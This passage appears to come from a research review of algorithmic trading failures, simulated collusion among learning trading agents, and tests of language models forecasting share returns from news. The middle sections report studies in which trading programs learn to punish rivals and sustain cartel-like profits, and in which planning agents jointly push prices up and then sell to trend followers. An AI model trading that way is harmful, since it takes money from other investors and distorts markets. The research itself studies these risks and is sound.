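Jane Street also took the dispute to India's securities tribunal. In September 2026 it argued that earlier investigations by SEBI and the National Stock Exchange had found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, 2026). It denied manipulation again on 5 October (Deccan Chronicle, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*, 2026). SEBI replied the next day that the firm was asking for an "absurd" amount of data and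 trying to delay the case (VCCircle, *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data*, 2026). On 7 October, the tribunal was still hearing arguments about which documents Jane Street should get (Business Standard, *SAT seeks details of documents Sebi shared with Jane Street beyond duty*, 2026), and the allegations remained unproven.

### Errors, detection and repairs

| Case | Main error | Who noticed, and when | What changed |
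|---|---|---|---|
| LTCM | Models underestimated how far prices could move together and left out rivals | The fund, its lenders and its rivals, within weeks | Pressure on lenders to check hedge funds' debts |
| Flash crash | Instructions ignored price and relied on volume | The exchange's computer, after 13 minutes | Automatic pauses for single shares |
| Knight Capital | Old code ignored completed orders | Staff, at the market's opening, but they took 45 minutes to stop it | An outside review of Knight's software and controls |
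| Sarao | Other traders' programs treated fake orders as real | Some traders early on; prosecutors charged him after six years | Prosecutions under a new law |
| Jane Street (alleged) | Options traders took a distorted index at face value | SEBI, after press reports in April 2024 | No final ruling |

The accidents came to light much faster than the deliberate exploitation. Knight's staff could see its positions grow by billions of dollars, whereas a program that Sarao exploited lost perhaps one tick at a time. A trader who makes thousands of small bets, many of them losing, would struggle to tell such losses from bad luck. Sarao also misled regulators in 2014 by saying he "rarely" placed orders that followed the market price.

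The accidents also suggest that simple limits can be more useful than better forecasts. A five-second pause helped to end the flash crash, although the exchange's computer triggered it without identifying the cause of the fall in prices. At Knight, a working $2 million limit could have stopped the trading almost at once. But such limits do little against a spoofer who moves the price by one tick.

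Firms often fix only the exact fault that caused their last loss. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market. It changed the system involved but didn't consider whether its other programs could also send bad orders. The SEC criticised this narrow response after the far bigger accident ten months later.

That earlier loss also shows why public cases are a biased sample. It appears in the SEC's order only because the later disaster led to an investigation. Firms have little reason to publicise errors they catch in time, and successful spoofers have good reason to stay quiet. So these cases can show how trading programs fail, but not how often. Knight's order-sending program normally handled at least 1% of all US share trading, and the days when it worked properly did not require an official report.

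## Experiments with learning agents in simulated markets

Jane Street and SEBI are still arguing about why the firm bought bank shares on certain mornings, and trading records alone may not settle the question. In a simulated market, researchers set an asset's true value, decide what each trader knows, and can calculate what the traders would earn if they simply competed. They can also force one program to place a different order and see how its rivals react. Simulations are also useful because market data don't show who is using which algorithm, as *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) points out.

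*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) reports simulations in which trading programs earned nearly as much as a cartel, a group of competitors that acts as one. The programs had no instructions to cooperate and couldn't communicate. Their profits were high in some markets because they punished each other for trading too much, and in others because they were bad at learning.

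### Why it pays to hold back

The simulation extends Kyle's model of market impact. In each period, a new asset trades and then expires. Its value varies at random around an average of 1, and two programs receive this value in advance. Noise traders buy or sell at random. Another group of investors ignores news, buying when the price is below 1 and selling when it is above. A market maker sees only the combined total of orders from the programs and noise traders, and sets a price that keeps its own holdings small and is reasonably close to the asset's value.

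In the main version, each unit bought raises the price by about 0.002. Suppose the asset is worth 2 this time. Leaving out noise, the paper's formulas give these results:

| What the two programs do | Orders | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act as a cartel | 125 each | 1.50 | 62.5 each |
| Compete | 167 each | 1.67 | 55.6 each |
| One cheats on the cartel | 187.5 and 125 | 1.625 | 70.3 for the cheat, 46.9 for the other |

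The cartel stops buying once the price has made half its possible rise, just as Farmer's lone trader does. But each member can earn more by cheating, so two programs that maximize only today's profit end up competing. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, because neither program can earn more by changing only its own order.

Dou and colleagues measure success with an index that is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the cartel profit. With two programs, the cartel profit is only 12.5% higher than the competitive profit.

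### How the programs learn

The programs use Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Each program keeps a table with a score for every possible order in every situation. A situation consists of the last price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value. With 31 prices, 10 values and 15 possible orders, the table has 46,500 scores. After each trade, the program updates one of them:

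new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best score in the next situation)

The last term makes an order's score depend on future profits as well. If a big order today leads to a situation in which profits are poor, its score falls. At first the program mostly picks orders at random, and over time it increasingly picks the one with the highest score. It has no model of its rival, nor any representation that a rival exists.

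Dou and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times. A run ended only when both programs' choices had stayed the same for a million periods in a row, which took between 20 million and 50 billion periods.

### Punishment in quiet markets

When there is little noise trading, cheating is visible in the price. In the low-noise market, a typical noise order moves the price by 0.0002, while the cheat in the table moves it by 0.125. The programs' profit index averaged about 0.75 in this market, which means they earned about 10% more than competing traders would.

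To find out why, Dou and colleagues forced one program to place a larger order for a single period. It earned more in that period, and its rival lost. In the next period both programs traded aggressively, and both earned less than usual. When the researchers removed the last price from the programs' tables, so neither could detect cheating, the index dropped to zero. This is strong evidence that the threat of punishment kept profits up.

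The programs learned to place small orders without any reasoning about threats. Early on, large orders scored well because the rival was trading at random. Once both programs always placed large orders, profits were poor and the scores for large orders fell. Small orders eventually scored higher after a moderate price move, and placing them kept price moves moderate, so the programs kept placing them. After a big price move, large orders still had the best score.

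The programs can't distinguish cheating from random orders. When the researchers added a random order equal to 2.5% of a program's usual order, both programs reacted as if someone had cheated, but they did not react to one equal to 0.25%.

### A learning bias in noisy markets

In the noisy version, a typical noise order moves the price by 0.2, more than the cheat does. Dou and colleagues prove that punishing suspicious prices can't sustain a cartel when there is too much noise. Yet their programs made about as much money in the noisy market as in the quiet one.

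Both programs drift towards small orders, which happens to be what a cartel would choose, because of a flaw in how they learn. Noise of that size raises or lowers the profit on an order of 187.5 units by 37.5, but the profit on an order of 125 by only 25. If a large order happens to lose a lot, the program gives it a low score and avoids it, so the score is never corrected. If a large order happens to do very well, the program keeps using it until the average comes back down. Only bad luck therefore has a lasting effect, and it affects large orders most because noise changes their profits more.

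| | Quiet market | Noisy market |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit per program | about 54 | about 54 |
| Who loses | Investors who ignore news (108) | Investors who ignore news (88), noise traders (20) |
| Rival's response to a forced large order | Trades aggressively in the next period | None |
| Effect of making programs care more about the future | Higher profits | Hardly any |

In the noisy market, a program forced to place a larger order made more money and was not punished, so each program had been passing up profit. Dou and colleagues call collusion through punishment "artificial intelligence" and collusion through biased learning "artificial stupidity".

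The index was lowest at medium levels of noise, where neither mechanism works well. Punishment also requires plenty of investors who ignore news. When there are too few, the market maker concentrates on getting the price right, informed traders have to trade cautiously to avoid revealing what they know, and it is too hard to infer from the price what a rival did. The programs then reached high profits only through the bias, whatever the level of noise. Adding programs, up to nine, generally lowered the index in both kinds of market. Both mechanisms made prices less informative and the market less liquid.

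The equal profits are the most useful result for judging machine competence. Nobody could have told from earnings alone which pair of programs had learned to deter cheating and which had learned something false.

### Whether this is collusion

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires a secret agreement, while the Wharton paper itself states that there was no agreement, communication or intent.

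Dou and colleagues define collusion by what traders do. Under their definition, traders collude when they earn more than they would by competing and each passes up a quick gain it could make at the others' expense. Goldstein argues that regulators look for communication because people find it hard to sustain collusion without it, and that this approach may not work for programs that can collude without communicating.

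In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) take a position between the two: collusion doesn't require an agreement, but it does require enforcement, meaning that members who cheat are punished. I find this the most useful definition. It supports Brown on the noisy market, where two programs make the same mistake without any enforcement, and Dou and colleagues concede that a stricter definition might exclude that case. The quiet market is harder to dismiss as ordinary trading, because profits there collapsed as soon as the programs lost the ability to punish. The definition doesn't settle whether the law should treat that behavior as wrongdoing.

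### Different learners, different results

Tran and Yu also put Q-learners into a version of Kyle's market without the investors who ignore news. The programs limited their trading almost as much as a cartel would, but neither reacted when the other cheated, and cheating was profitable. This supports the learning-bias explanation. When the programs could also learn from what other orders would have earned, the bias disappeared.

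Other experiments, mostly on firms setting product prices, show the same sensitivity. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) lists earlier studies that traced apparent collusion to programs that experimented too little, or to the structure of the learning rule. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), some programs based on neural networks did reach a cooperative outcome, so the effect isn't limited to programs that use simple score tables.

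The number of traders may matter less than a 2022 study by Cartea and colleagues suggested. In that study, programs acting as dealers stopped earning extra profits once there were five or more of them. In Pastushkov's *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024), 100 traders used a central exchange, yet over 2,500 rounds the price still stayed slightly below the level it would have reached if every trader had invested all its wealth. Each trader chose whether to pay for a perfect forecast and whether to invest 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its wealth. The traders saw neither each other's choices nor how many rivals they had, so they couldn't punish one another.

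Pastushkov suggests that the market's design may explain the difference. His traders buy from a seller who sells a fixed number of shares at any price, whereas the customers in Cartea's model can refuse a bad offer. The effect was small, however, and some of it may not be cooperation, because the traders never stop experimenting, and whenever one tries investing 1%, demand falls and the price can fall too.

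All the programs in Dou and colleagues' main experiments use the same algorithm with the same settings. In an earlier draft, they admit that a better algorithm could disrupt the profits that come from the learning bias, but they think nobody would adopt one, because rivals would follow and everyone's profits would shrink. I doubt this, because high-frequency traders face the same choice about faster equipment and keep buying it.

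More capable algorithms may also find more harmful strategies. Dou, Goldstein and Ji's follow-up, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, lets the programs plan ahead. When the asset's value rises, they buy together until it is overpriced, then sell to traders who follow the trend. This is closer to strategy than anything the simpler programs did, because each program has to act for a later profit despite the risk that a partner will pull out early.

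### Language models as traders

Language models learn a good deal about trading during training, so they don't have to start from random orders. Lopez-Lira used them as traders in a simulated market in 2025, and others have followed. Devdiscourse's *AI traders replicate human bias and trigger market bubbles* (2026) describes one experiment in which AI agents showed the same biases as human investors and, under some conditions, produced bubbles and crashes.

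Tran and Yu tested ten language models as traders, including GPT-5.5. They described Kyle's market to each model in plain words, told it to maximise its total profit, and showed it the last 30 periods and its own notes. The prompt didn't mention competition or punishment. To test for enforcement, they copied a running market, forced one trader in the copy to trade aggressively for one period, and compared its rival's behaviour in the two versions. Both versions used the same random numbers, so any difference should come from the forced trade.

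None of the models punished a rival unless instructed to in the prompt. Only two of 140 tests showed a significant response, no more than chance would produce. The test does work, because it detected punishment in models that the researchers had instructed to punish. Most of the language models also did not trade well, earning profits at or below the competitive level.

Some models still looked like members of a cartel. If noise trading doubles, each trader should double its order, because the noise hides the order better and the price moves less. Models that answered without reasoning first raised their orders by only 2% to 27%. If a model trades at exactly the competitive level and then fails to react when noise doubles, it trades half as much as a competitor should, which is less than the three-quarters a cartel would trade. A researcher who looked only at order size would conclude that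 the model was colluding. GPT-5.5, which reasoned first, adjusted properly and traded at about the competitive level.

A similar accident happened when Tran and Yu trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, by letting it trade against copies of itself. It learned to order exactly the number that the prompt gave as the asset's value. A cartel in this market would have ordered 1.06 times that number. Because the model's orders were so close to a cartel's, it earned about 15% more than traders who competed would have, which matched a cartel's profit within the margin of error. It placed the same orders when it had no rival.

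Real enforcement emerged in a game where two firms set prices. A small language model trained against a rival that kept undercutting it learned to match each cut. When two copies of this model met, they kept prices high, and in four of nine training runs a 10% price cut cost the firm that made it more than it gained. But no language model discovered the price war that would have stopped the original rival from undercutting. In each run, the model tried such a war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 opportunities, too rarely to learn that it worked. Q-learners, which try everything, found it in 49 of 50 runs, but needed thirty times as much experience.

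The models' writing was a poor guide to their behavior. Several wrote about price wars or retaliation in the pricing game, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated. When traders based on Qwen3-8B could message each other, they mostly proposed acting together, but then did nothing when one of them stopped cooperating.

Tran and Yu didn't test frontier models from companies other than OpenAI, and they gave the models no tools, so stronger systems might behave differently. Their sessions also lasted at most 200 periods, which left the models little time to discover a rival's habits.

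### What carries over to real markets

People may behave differently in laboratory experiments than they do with real money at stake. Goldstein thinks this is much less of a worry with AI agents, because they don't know whether they are in a laboratory. That is true of a program that uses a score table, but what it learns still depends on its opponents and on how long they stay the same.

If each period lasted one second of a US trading day, the shortest of Dou and colleagues' runs would take over three years and the longest about 8,500 years. The rules, the assets and the rival's learning method would have to stay the same throughout. The program would also try each possible order at random more than a million times, with real money. New funds would arrive during that time, and in the noisy market any of them could make money by trading more.

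Firms can avoid most of that cost by training in a simulation first, and Dou and colleagues say that hedge funds often do this with the programs that execute their orders. But a program trained that way has learned to respond to the opponents in its own simulation. The punishment in the quiet market works only because both programs have learned to respond to the same prices, and a rival firm's program may have learned something else. Goldstein also says in the slides for his talk that early theoretical work suggests humans may still have an advantage over such programs in many cases, and his paper points out that humans can have information the algorithms lack.

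The results are most likely to carry over to real markets if competing firms use the same model. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* warns that such agents may share their errors, which could produce accidental cartels as well as crowded trades. Two firms could also, without planning it, end up like the two price-setting copies that matched each other's cuts. A regulator could look for this by forcing one agent to cheat, but nobody can copy a live market exactly, so the test would have to use a replica.

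## Language models that predict returns from news

Researchers have also tested language models on real share prices by showing a model a headline, asking whether it is good or bad for the company, and checking what the shares did next. Strategies built this way have had Sharpe ratios of 3 or more on past data. But some of the price movements the models matched came too early for anyone to trade on, and some models had been trained on text that reported the outcome. In the strictest test so far, on news from 2026, researchers found no edge that a trader could have used.

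### From headlines to returns

Most of this work builds on *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (Lopez-Lira and Tang, 2023), a revised version of which appeared in a finance journal in 2026. Lopez-Lira and Tang asked GPT-4 to classify headlines about 4,123 US companies as positive, negative or neutral for the share price. The headlines ran from October 2021 to May 2024, after the model's training data ended, and the model had no special training in finance.

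The model's scores closely matched the market's first reaction. A portfolio based on them moved in the predicted direction on 93.3% of days for overnight headlines and 88.8% for headlines during the trading day. These figures describe whole portfolios, so the model was probably right much less often about single companies. If it judged a hundred unrelated and equally large price movements each day, with a 57% chance of predicting each one correctly, the portfolio would move in the predicted direction on about nine days in ten.

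A trader who bought when the market opened would have missed most of that first reaction. Suppose a share closes at $100, the company announces good results at 7 p.m., and the share opens the next morning at $103 and closes at $103.30. The model correctly classifies the news as good, but a trader who waits for the open has to pay $103 and can earn only the later drift, about 0.3%. The 3% overnight gain goes to people who already owned the share or who bought it in the thin trading outside normal hours.

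Lopez-Lira and Tang found a drift of this kind. A strategy that bought companies with good overnight news and bet against those with bad news made an average of 0.34% a day before costs. The strategy opens and closes both sets of positions every day, so if buying and later selling a share costs 0.20%, the two sides together cost 0.40% a day and the strategy loses money. Lopez-Lira and Tang say only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could have profited.

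The drift was strongest for small companies and after bad news. It also depended on the subject of the news, as prices absorbed earnings reports and clinical trial results almost at once but reacted too little at first to news about insiders' share dealings or specialised conferences. The drift strategy did better with larger models, with a Sharpe ratio of 2.97 for GPT-4 and 1.66 for GPT-3.5. It lost money with most of the simplest models.

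The strategy's Sharpe ratio fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023, and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that prices became more accurate as more investors used language models. This is plausible, but the data don't show who was trading on the headlines, and the fall is only slightly larger than chance could easily produce. An annualized ratio estimated from three months of returns is uncertain by about 2 in either direction, and one estimated from five months by about 1.5.

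### When the model has read the outcome

Because ChatGPT was new, researchers had few headlines from after its training period to test it on. Testing it on older ones creates look-ahead bias, in which a forecast uses information that wasn't available at the time. If a model's training data runs through 2021, it probably includes both headlines from 2020 and articles about what happened next.

In July 2020, the camera company Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave the model Llama-3.3-70B only Kodak's name, its ticker symbol and the date, and asked whether the share had gone up or down. The model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%. If it also calls the loan headline good news, that is little evidence of how well it judges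 news about loans, because it may be remembering the price rise.

### Removing the company's name

One remedy for look-ahead bias is to hide which company the news is about. In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) replaced the names of companies and their well-known products with "Blahblahblah", since a headline about a new iPhone would reveal that the company is Apple. They had GPT-3.5 score the original and altered versions of each headline from January 2015 to September 2021, when the model's training data ended.

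The researchers expected trades based on the named headlines to earn more, because the names could help the model remember what happened next. Trades based on the anonymous headlines earned more instead, averaging 0.31% a day rather than 0.25% in a broad collection of headlines, and 0.14% rather than 0.11% in a collection about S&P 500 companies. The evidence for a difference is weaker in the broad collection (p = 0.066) than in the S&P 500 collection (p = 0.017).

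Glasserman and Lin attribute this to a distraction effect, in which the model's general knowledge of a company interferes with its reading of the headline. When told that Pfizer would buy Allergan for $160 billion, GPT-3.5 called the news bad for Allergan. With Allergan's name removed, it called the news good. The shares rose 6%, but the deal collapsed six months later, so the model's first answer may have been right for that later date.

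They reason that memory of the next day's price can only help, so the harm from distraction must have outweighed that help. This holds only if replacing a company's name removes the memory, but later tests found that models often recognise a company without its name. The comparison measures the net effect of removing names, which may be quite different from the effect of removing everything the model remembers.

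### Asking for the answer without the news

Gao and colleagues measured the model's memory directly. For each company and day, they asked the same question as for Kodak and added the probabilities the model gave to "up" and "down", leaving out "unknown". This sum, which they call lookahead propensity, is near 1 when the model's recall of the day is confident and near 0 when it isn't.

For 23% of 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023, the model gave a probability close to 100% that it remembered the direction of the stock's return. This probability, called lookahead propensity, was practically zero for every company and day in 2024, after the model's training data ended. The remembered direction also predicted returns when the prompt contained no headline, so some of these memories were accurate.

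The researchers then checked whether headline scores predicted returns better on days the model remembered. On average, the next-day return was 0.21% higher after a good score than after a neutral one. This difference was 0.14% for days the model didn't remember at all and 0.30% for days it recalled with certainty. A one-standard-deviation increase in lookahead propensity raised the difference by about 32% of its average size.

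Part of that difference may arise because headlines mattered more in 2020, when lookahead propensity was highest and prices swung wildly. The 2024 data can't settle this, because the model had no memory of any day that year. But headline scores still predicted the next day's returns in 2024, so memory isn't necessary for prediction. The effect that year was 0.44%, twice the earlier average.

### Models that stop at a date

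A more thorough remedy is to train a model only on old text. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DATEDGPT*, built twelve small language models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each learned from about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text that a web crawler had collected by the end of that model's year. To teach the models to follow instructions, the researchers had a modern model write example questions and answers. To keep later knowledge from leaking in, they allowed it to use only words from a document of the right year, plus simple connecting words.

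The researchers gave each year's headlines to the model whose training data ended the year before. They then gave all 61,290 headlines, from 2014 to 2024, to the 2024 model, whose training data could have covered most of the outcomes. The table compares these results with those of the two earlier tests. PIT-4B is a larger family of models with dated training cutoffs, from another team.

| Test | Measure | Bias possible | Bias reduced or removed |
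|---|---|---|---|
| Names removed, broad headlines | Daily return | 0.25% | 0.31% |
| Names removed, S&P 500 headlines | Daily return | 0.11% | 0.14% |
| Lookahead propensity | Effect of a good score on the next day's return | 0.30% (remembered) | 0.14% (not remembered) |
| DatedGPT | Sharpe ratio | 3.65 | 3.20 |
| DatedGPT | Daily return | 1.02% | 0.73% |
| PIT-4B | Sharpe ratio | 3.52 | 3.37 |

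For DatedGPT, removing the bias cut the average return by 28% but the Sharpe ratio by only 12%, because returns also became less volatile. Yan and colleagues also report a "lookahead premium" of 0.264%, which measures how strongly disagreements between the 2024 model and the dated ones predicted returns, not the loss from removing the bias. The effect of the scores themselves fell by much less, from 0.330% to 0.283% for a typical difference in score.

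Look-ahead bias therefore inflated these backtests but did not produce most of the result. It could matter more for bigger models. DatedGPT has only 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while the Llama model that had memorized the Kodak event has 70 billion and can probably store many more events.

Training a leading model from scratch for every year would cost far too much. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, propose correcting a large model while it writes. They train one small model on the knowledge to forget and another on the knowledge to keep, and then adjust the large model's score for each possible next word:

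adjusted score = large model's score + α × (score from "keep" model − score from "forget" model)

The number α sets the strength of the correction. If the "forget" model scores the name of a company that was later taken over much higher than the "keep" model does, the large model becomes less likely to write that name. In Merchant and Levy's tests, the correction made the large model much less likely to repeat mergers it had memorised. The method can fail when the small models' answer format differs from the large model's, and they didn't test whether it changes the returns from trading on news.

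Training a model only on text from before a cutoff date doesn't remove hindsight about technology. The 2013 version of DatedGPT contains no later facts, but nobody could have built it in 2013 because it uses the transformer design, which was introduced in 2017. Its Sharpe ratio therefore reflects what a trader could have earned with a tool that competitors didn't have.

### A blinded test on news from 2026

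Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, tried to rule out memory, hindsight and selective reporting in one study. They used news about S&P 500 companies and trained a model on data from July 2024 to June 2025. They made all their choices using data from the second half of 2025, and kept January to July 2026 for one final test.

The researchers wrote down their hypotheses, trading strategies and statistical tests on 24 October 2026, before producing any results. Four days later they fixed the plan and the code with a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a file. A software lock released the 2026 outcomes only to code that matched the hash. The test period was already over and its prices were public. Five of the researchers had also published a study of news reactions that included early 2026, so they knew something about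 the period, but they couldn't adjust the plan after seeing how their models did.

The main models were decision models, which take a description of a situation and a question with fixed answers, and return a probability for each answer rather than text. At 9:15 a.m., fifteen minutes before the market opened, each model received the news since the previous close, with names, dates and price movements removed. It gave a probability to each of nine levels, from a very large fall to a very large rise, for how the share would do over the next five days compared with the market and its industry. The researchers averaged the levels, weighted by probability, to get a forecast. For example, if a model gave 60% to no change, 30% to a rise of 0.75 typical daily moves and 10% to a rise of 1.5, its forecast would be a rise of 0.375 typical daily moves.

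They then split each day's price movement at the open, as in the example of the $103 share, and subtracted the part due to the market and the industry. The table shows the information coefficients for Laya-Fin (the model they trained), its untrained version, and three commercial models. The coefficient here is the correlation between the ranking of the forecasts and the ranking of the movements, averaged over days.

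| Model | Whole day, late 2025 | Whole day, 2026 test | Overnight, 2026 test | After the open, 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya-Fin | 0.065 | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| Laya, untrained | 0.029 | 0.005 | 0.037 | −0.017 |
| d1-ultra | 0.097 | 0.039 | 0.074 | −0.001 |
| span-02 | 0.099 | 0.041 | 0.074 | −0.001 |
| drex-v2.0 | 0.075 | 0.044 | 0.077 | 0.002 |

Laya-Fin's coefficient was 0.055 in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.065 in the fourth, with a t-statistic of 3.6. In the final test it fell to 0.020, with a t-statistic of 1.7, and the data supported none of the five main hypotheses for this model. Some of the fall was to be expected because the researchers had chosen Laya-Fin for its good results, but the commercial models' coefficients also roughly halved. Looking for the cause afterwards, the researchers found that Laya-Fin's signal had persisted on days with earnings reports (0.134)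 and nearly disappeared on other days (0.013).

The commercial models' predictions matched the overnight move well but didn't match the move after the open at all. The overnight result may not be a forecast, because trading starts at 4 a.m. and part of the move had already happened when the models read the news at 9:15. The study doesn't separate that part from the rest. The match was closest when the latest article had arrived after 8 a.m. A trader who reacted within minutes might have earned something before the open, but the study can't show whether that was possible.

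### Costs, luck and small edges

Dehkordi and colleagues turned the forecasts into trading strategies and charged 0.10% for each purchase or sale. Laya-Fin's simplest strategy, which bought at the open and sold at the close, returned about 0.02% a day before costs, which were about 0.44% a day. A version that traded only on the most confident forecasts and held each position until the next day's close did better, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.88 before costs but −0.38 after.

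One strategy still made money after costs, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.50, but it held only one stock long and one short and traded on only a handful of days. The researchers had logged 545 trials by then, and after they corrected for that number, no strategy came close to the usual standard of evidence. In a later search, they found conditions under which the signal had seemed to work after the open in both quarters of 2025, with Sharpe ratios as high as 6.8. All of these strategies lost money after costs in 2026, which supports the decision to correct for the number of trials.

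The finding doesn't depend on the 0.10% cost per trade, which is high for shares of big companies. Even before costs, no strategy did better than the top 5% of strategies built on random signals.

Seven months is too short to rule out a small edge. Laya-Fin's coefficient after the open has a 95% confidence interval of −0.014 to 0.037, which includes the 0.015 of the imaginary bettor who wins 50.75% of the time. But an edge of that size would be worth little here. Suppose a share typically moves 1.5% between the open and the close, and the signal is two standard deviations above its average. By Grinold's rule, a coefficient of 0.015 gives a forecast of 0.045%, and 0.037 gives 0.11%. Both are less than the 0.20% it costs to buy and sell the share at the study's prices.

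The researchers also showed the models the price movement so far, at 10 a.m. and again after the close, and asked whether it was too small or too large for the news. Judging other traders' reactions is closer to strategy than reading a headline is, because it means finding their mistakes, but the models couldn't do it. When d1-ultra's forecasts implied that the market had reacted too little, the price still hadn't made up the difference 20 trading days later.

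### Recognising a company without its name

The researchers also tested whether hiding names had worked. They showed the models 400 of the masked news summaries, each with four possible companies from the same industry that were similar in size and amount of news coverage. A guess based only on the amount of coverage would be right 28% of the time. The commercial models picked the right company 62% to 74% of the time, and the untrained Laya model 32%.

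The original plan should have disqualified all the commercial models, but the researchers kept three for comparison and recorded that decision before seeing any 2026 results. These models came out in October 2026 and their makers don't disclose the training data, so it could include text about the test period.

However, a model can recognise a company without remembering its share price. Showing d1-ultra the real names raised its coefficient only from 0.026 to 0.029 on a sample of the test data. Memory should also make the models look better than they are, so it could have inflated the overnight results but is unlikely to explain why nothing was found after the open.

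Two of the researchers work at Zanista AI, which sells the news feed used in the study, and another works at the company that prepared the data. A seller of news would presumably prefer to find that news predicts prices, so these ties make the negative result more credible. Claude, an AI assistant, ran the analysis and drafted the paper under the researchers' direction.

The study provides much less evidence about the strongest general models. Decision models cost only a few cents per thousand answers and don't reason at length before they reply. The main comparison included only one model that writes text, chosen because its training data ended in April 2024, before the test period. Its coefficient fell from 0.052 to 0.001 on a sample of about 2,000 cases.

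### Why the backtests look so much better

DatedGPT's Sharpe ratio of 3.20 and GPT-4's 2.97 are both free of look-ahead bias. In the blinded test, buying at the open and selling at the close had a ratio of only 0.35 with Laya-Fin and 0.10 with d1-ultra. All four ratios are before costs. The studies differ in several ways that could explain the gap.

| | GPT-4 | DatedGPT | Blinded test |
|---|---|---|---|
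| Period | October 2021 – May 2024 | 2014–2024 | January–July 2026 |
| Companies | 4,123, many of them small | Listed companies in the news | S&P 500 |
| Return measured | Drift after the first reaction | The next day's return | From the open, from 10 a.m., or after the close |
| Main Sharpe ratio | Before costs | Before costs | Before and after costs |

Entry time matters a great deal if a backtest includes the overnight move after the news. On whole-day returns, d1-ultra has a coefficient of 0.039, which might seem tradable, but all of it came before the open. The overnight move can't be the main explanation for the GPT-4 result, because Lopez-Lira and Tang measured that result after the first reaction. The 2024 test by Gao and colleagues also assumed buying only at the close, hours after most of the headlines. Dehkordi and colleagues also tracked prices past the close and found no further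 movement towards their models' forecasts over the next day.

The choice of companies probably explains more. Glasserman and Lin ran the same strategy on both of their collections for October 2021 to December 2022, a period after GPT-3.5's training data ended. With company names left in the headlines, the strategy made 0.16% a day on the broad collection and 0.06% on the S&P 500 collection. The smaller return could easily be due to chance. So even in 2022, a backtest limited to the largest US companies would have found little.

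Small companies are also harder to trade. *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) lists data leakage and the extra return on illiquid shares among the pitfalls that researchers often understate. After a trading cost of 0.40%, DatedGPT's return of 0.73% a day would still be positive, with a Sharpe ratio of about 1.4. But there were only about 22 headlines per trading day, some of them neutral, so the strategy held few stocks at a time. A large fund's own trades would soon have moved the prices of those stocks against it.

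Results also depend on the period, though the evidence is mixed. The GPT-4 strategy weakened between 2021 and 2024, which is what we'd expect if other traders were learning to do the same thing. But the headline scores of Gao and colleagues worked better in 2024 than before. No study has run one model on the same kind of companies from 2014 to 2026, so we can't tell how much of the edge has decayed and how much never existed among large companies.

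Two other studies from 2026 suggest that little remains. *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News* (2026), by five of the researchers behind the blinded test, covers about 3,000 US companies, not only the largest. Prices had moved 0.58% in the direction of the news by the close on the day of publication, including any movement beforehand. Nearly two-thirds of that move reversed over the next 20 trading days. After an adjustment for price trends that exist with or without news, prices kept moving in the direction of the news when it contained hard numbers and reversed after softer stories.

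*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) found that shares beat the S&P 500 by 0.34% after good earnings news. Economists have documented this slow reaction for decades. But a cost of 0.027% per trade would have wiped out the difference in returns between the groups of headlines with the best and worst news. Most investors pay more than that to trade, though a market maker might not.

GPT-4 agreed with the market's first reaction on about nine days in ten without any training in finance, so these results don't mean that the models read the news badly. As in the Grossman–Stiglitz model, even a very good forecaster can earn almost nothing if the price already reflects its information.

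Dehkordi and colleagues have fixed the plan for another test, which will use news published from 22 October 2026 onwards. All of their models had been released by then, so their training data cannot include the outcomes. The test needs at least three months of news, including the earnings season of early 2027.

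## Language models that trade and forecast in real time

Live trading contests and forecasting tournaments guard against look-ahead bias in the same way as the next test that Dehkordi and colleagues have planned. A model that must give a probability in July for an event in September cannot have memorized the outcome during training.

Live tests are slow, and by the time a long one ends, better models have replaced the ones in it. Dan Schwarz, chief executive of the forecasting company FutureSearch, explains in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here* that his firm therefore relies mostly on "pastcasting", in which a model gets a snapshot of the internet from some months ago and forecasts events that have happened since. This let FutureSearch test the model Claude Fable within a day of its release, but pastcasting works only if no information from after the snapshot date has leaked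 into the snapshot or the training data. A short live test avoids both the wait and the leaks but contains very few independent bets. The public mostly hears from the winners of both short and long tests.

### A few weeks of live trading

In late 2025, Nof1, a company that wants to replace fixed question sets with real markets, ran a contest called Alpha Arena in which language models traded cryptocurrencies with real money for a few weeks. This is a big improvement on a backtest because real orders incur real fees and can't benefit from hindsight. However, the final ranking in such a contest is nearly worthless as a measure of skill.

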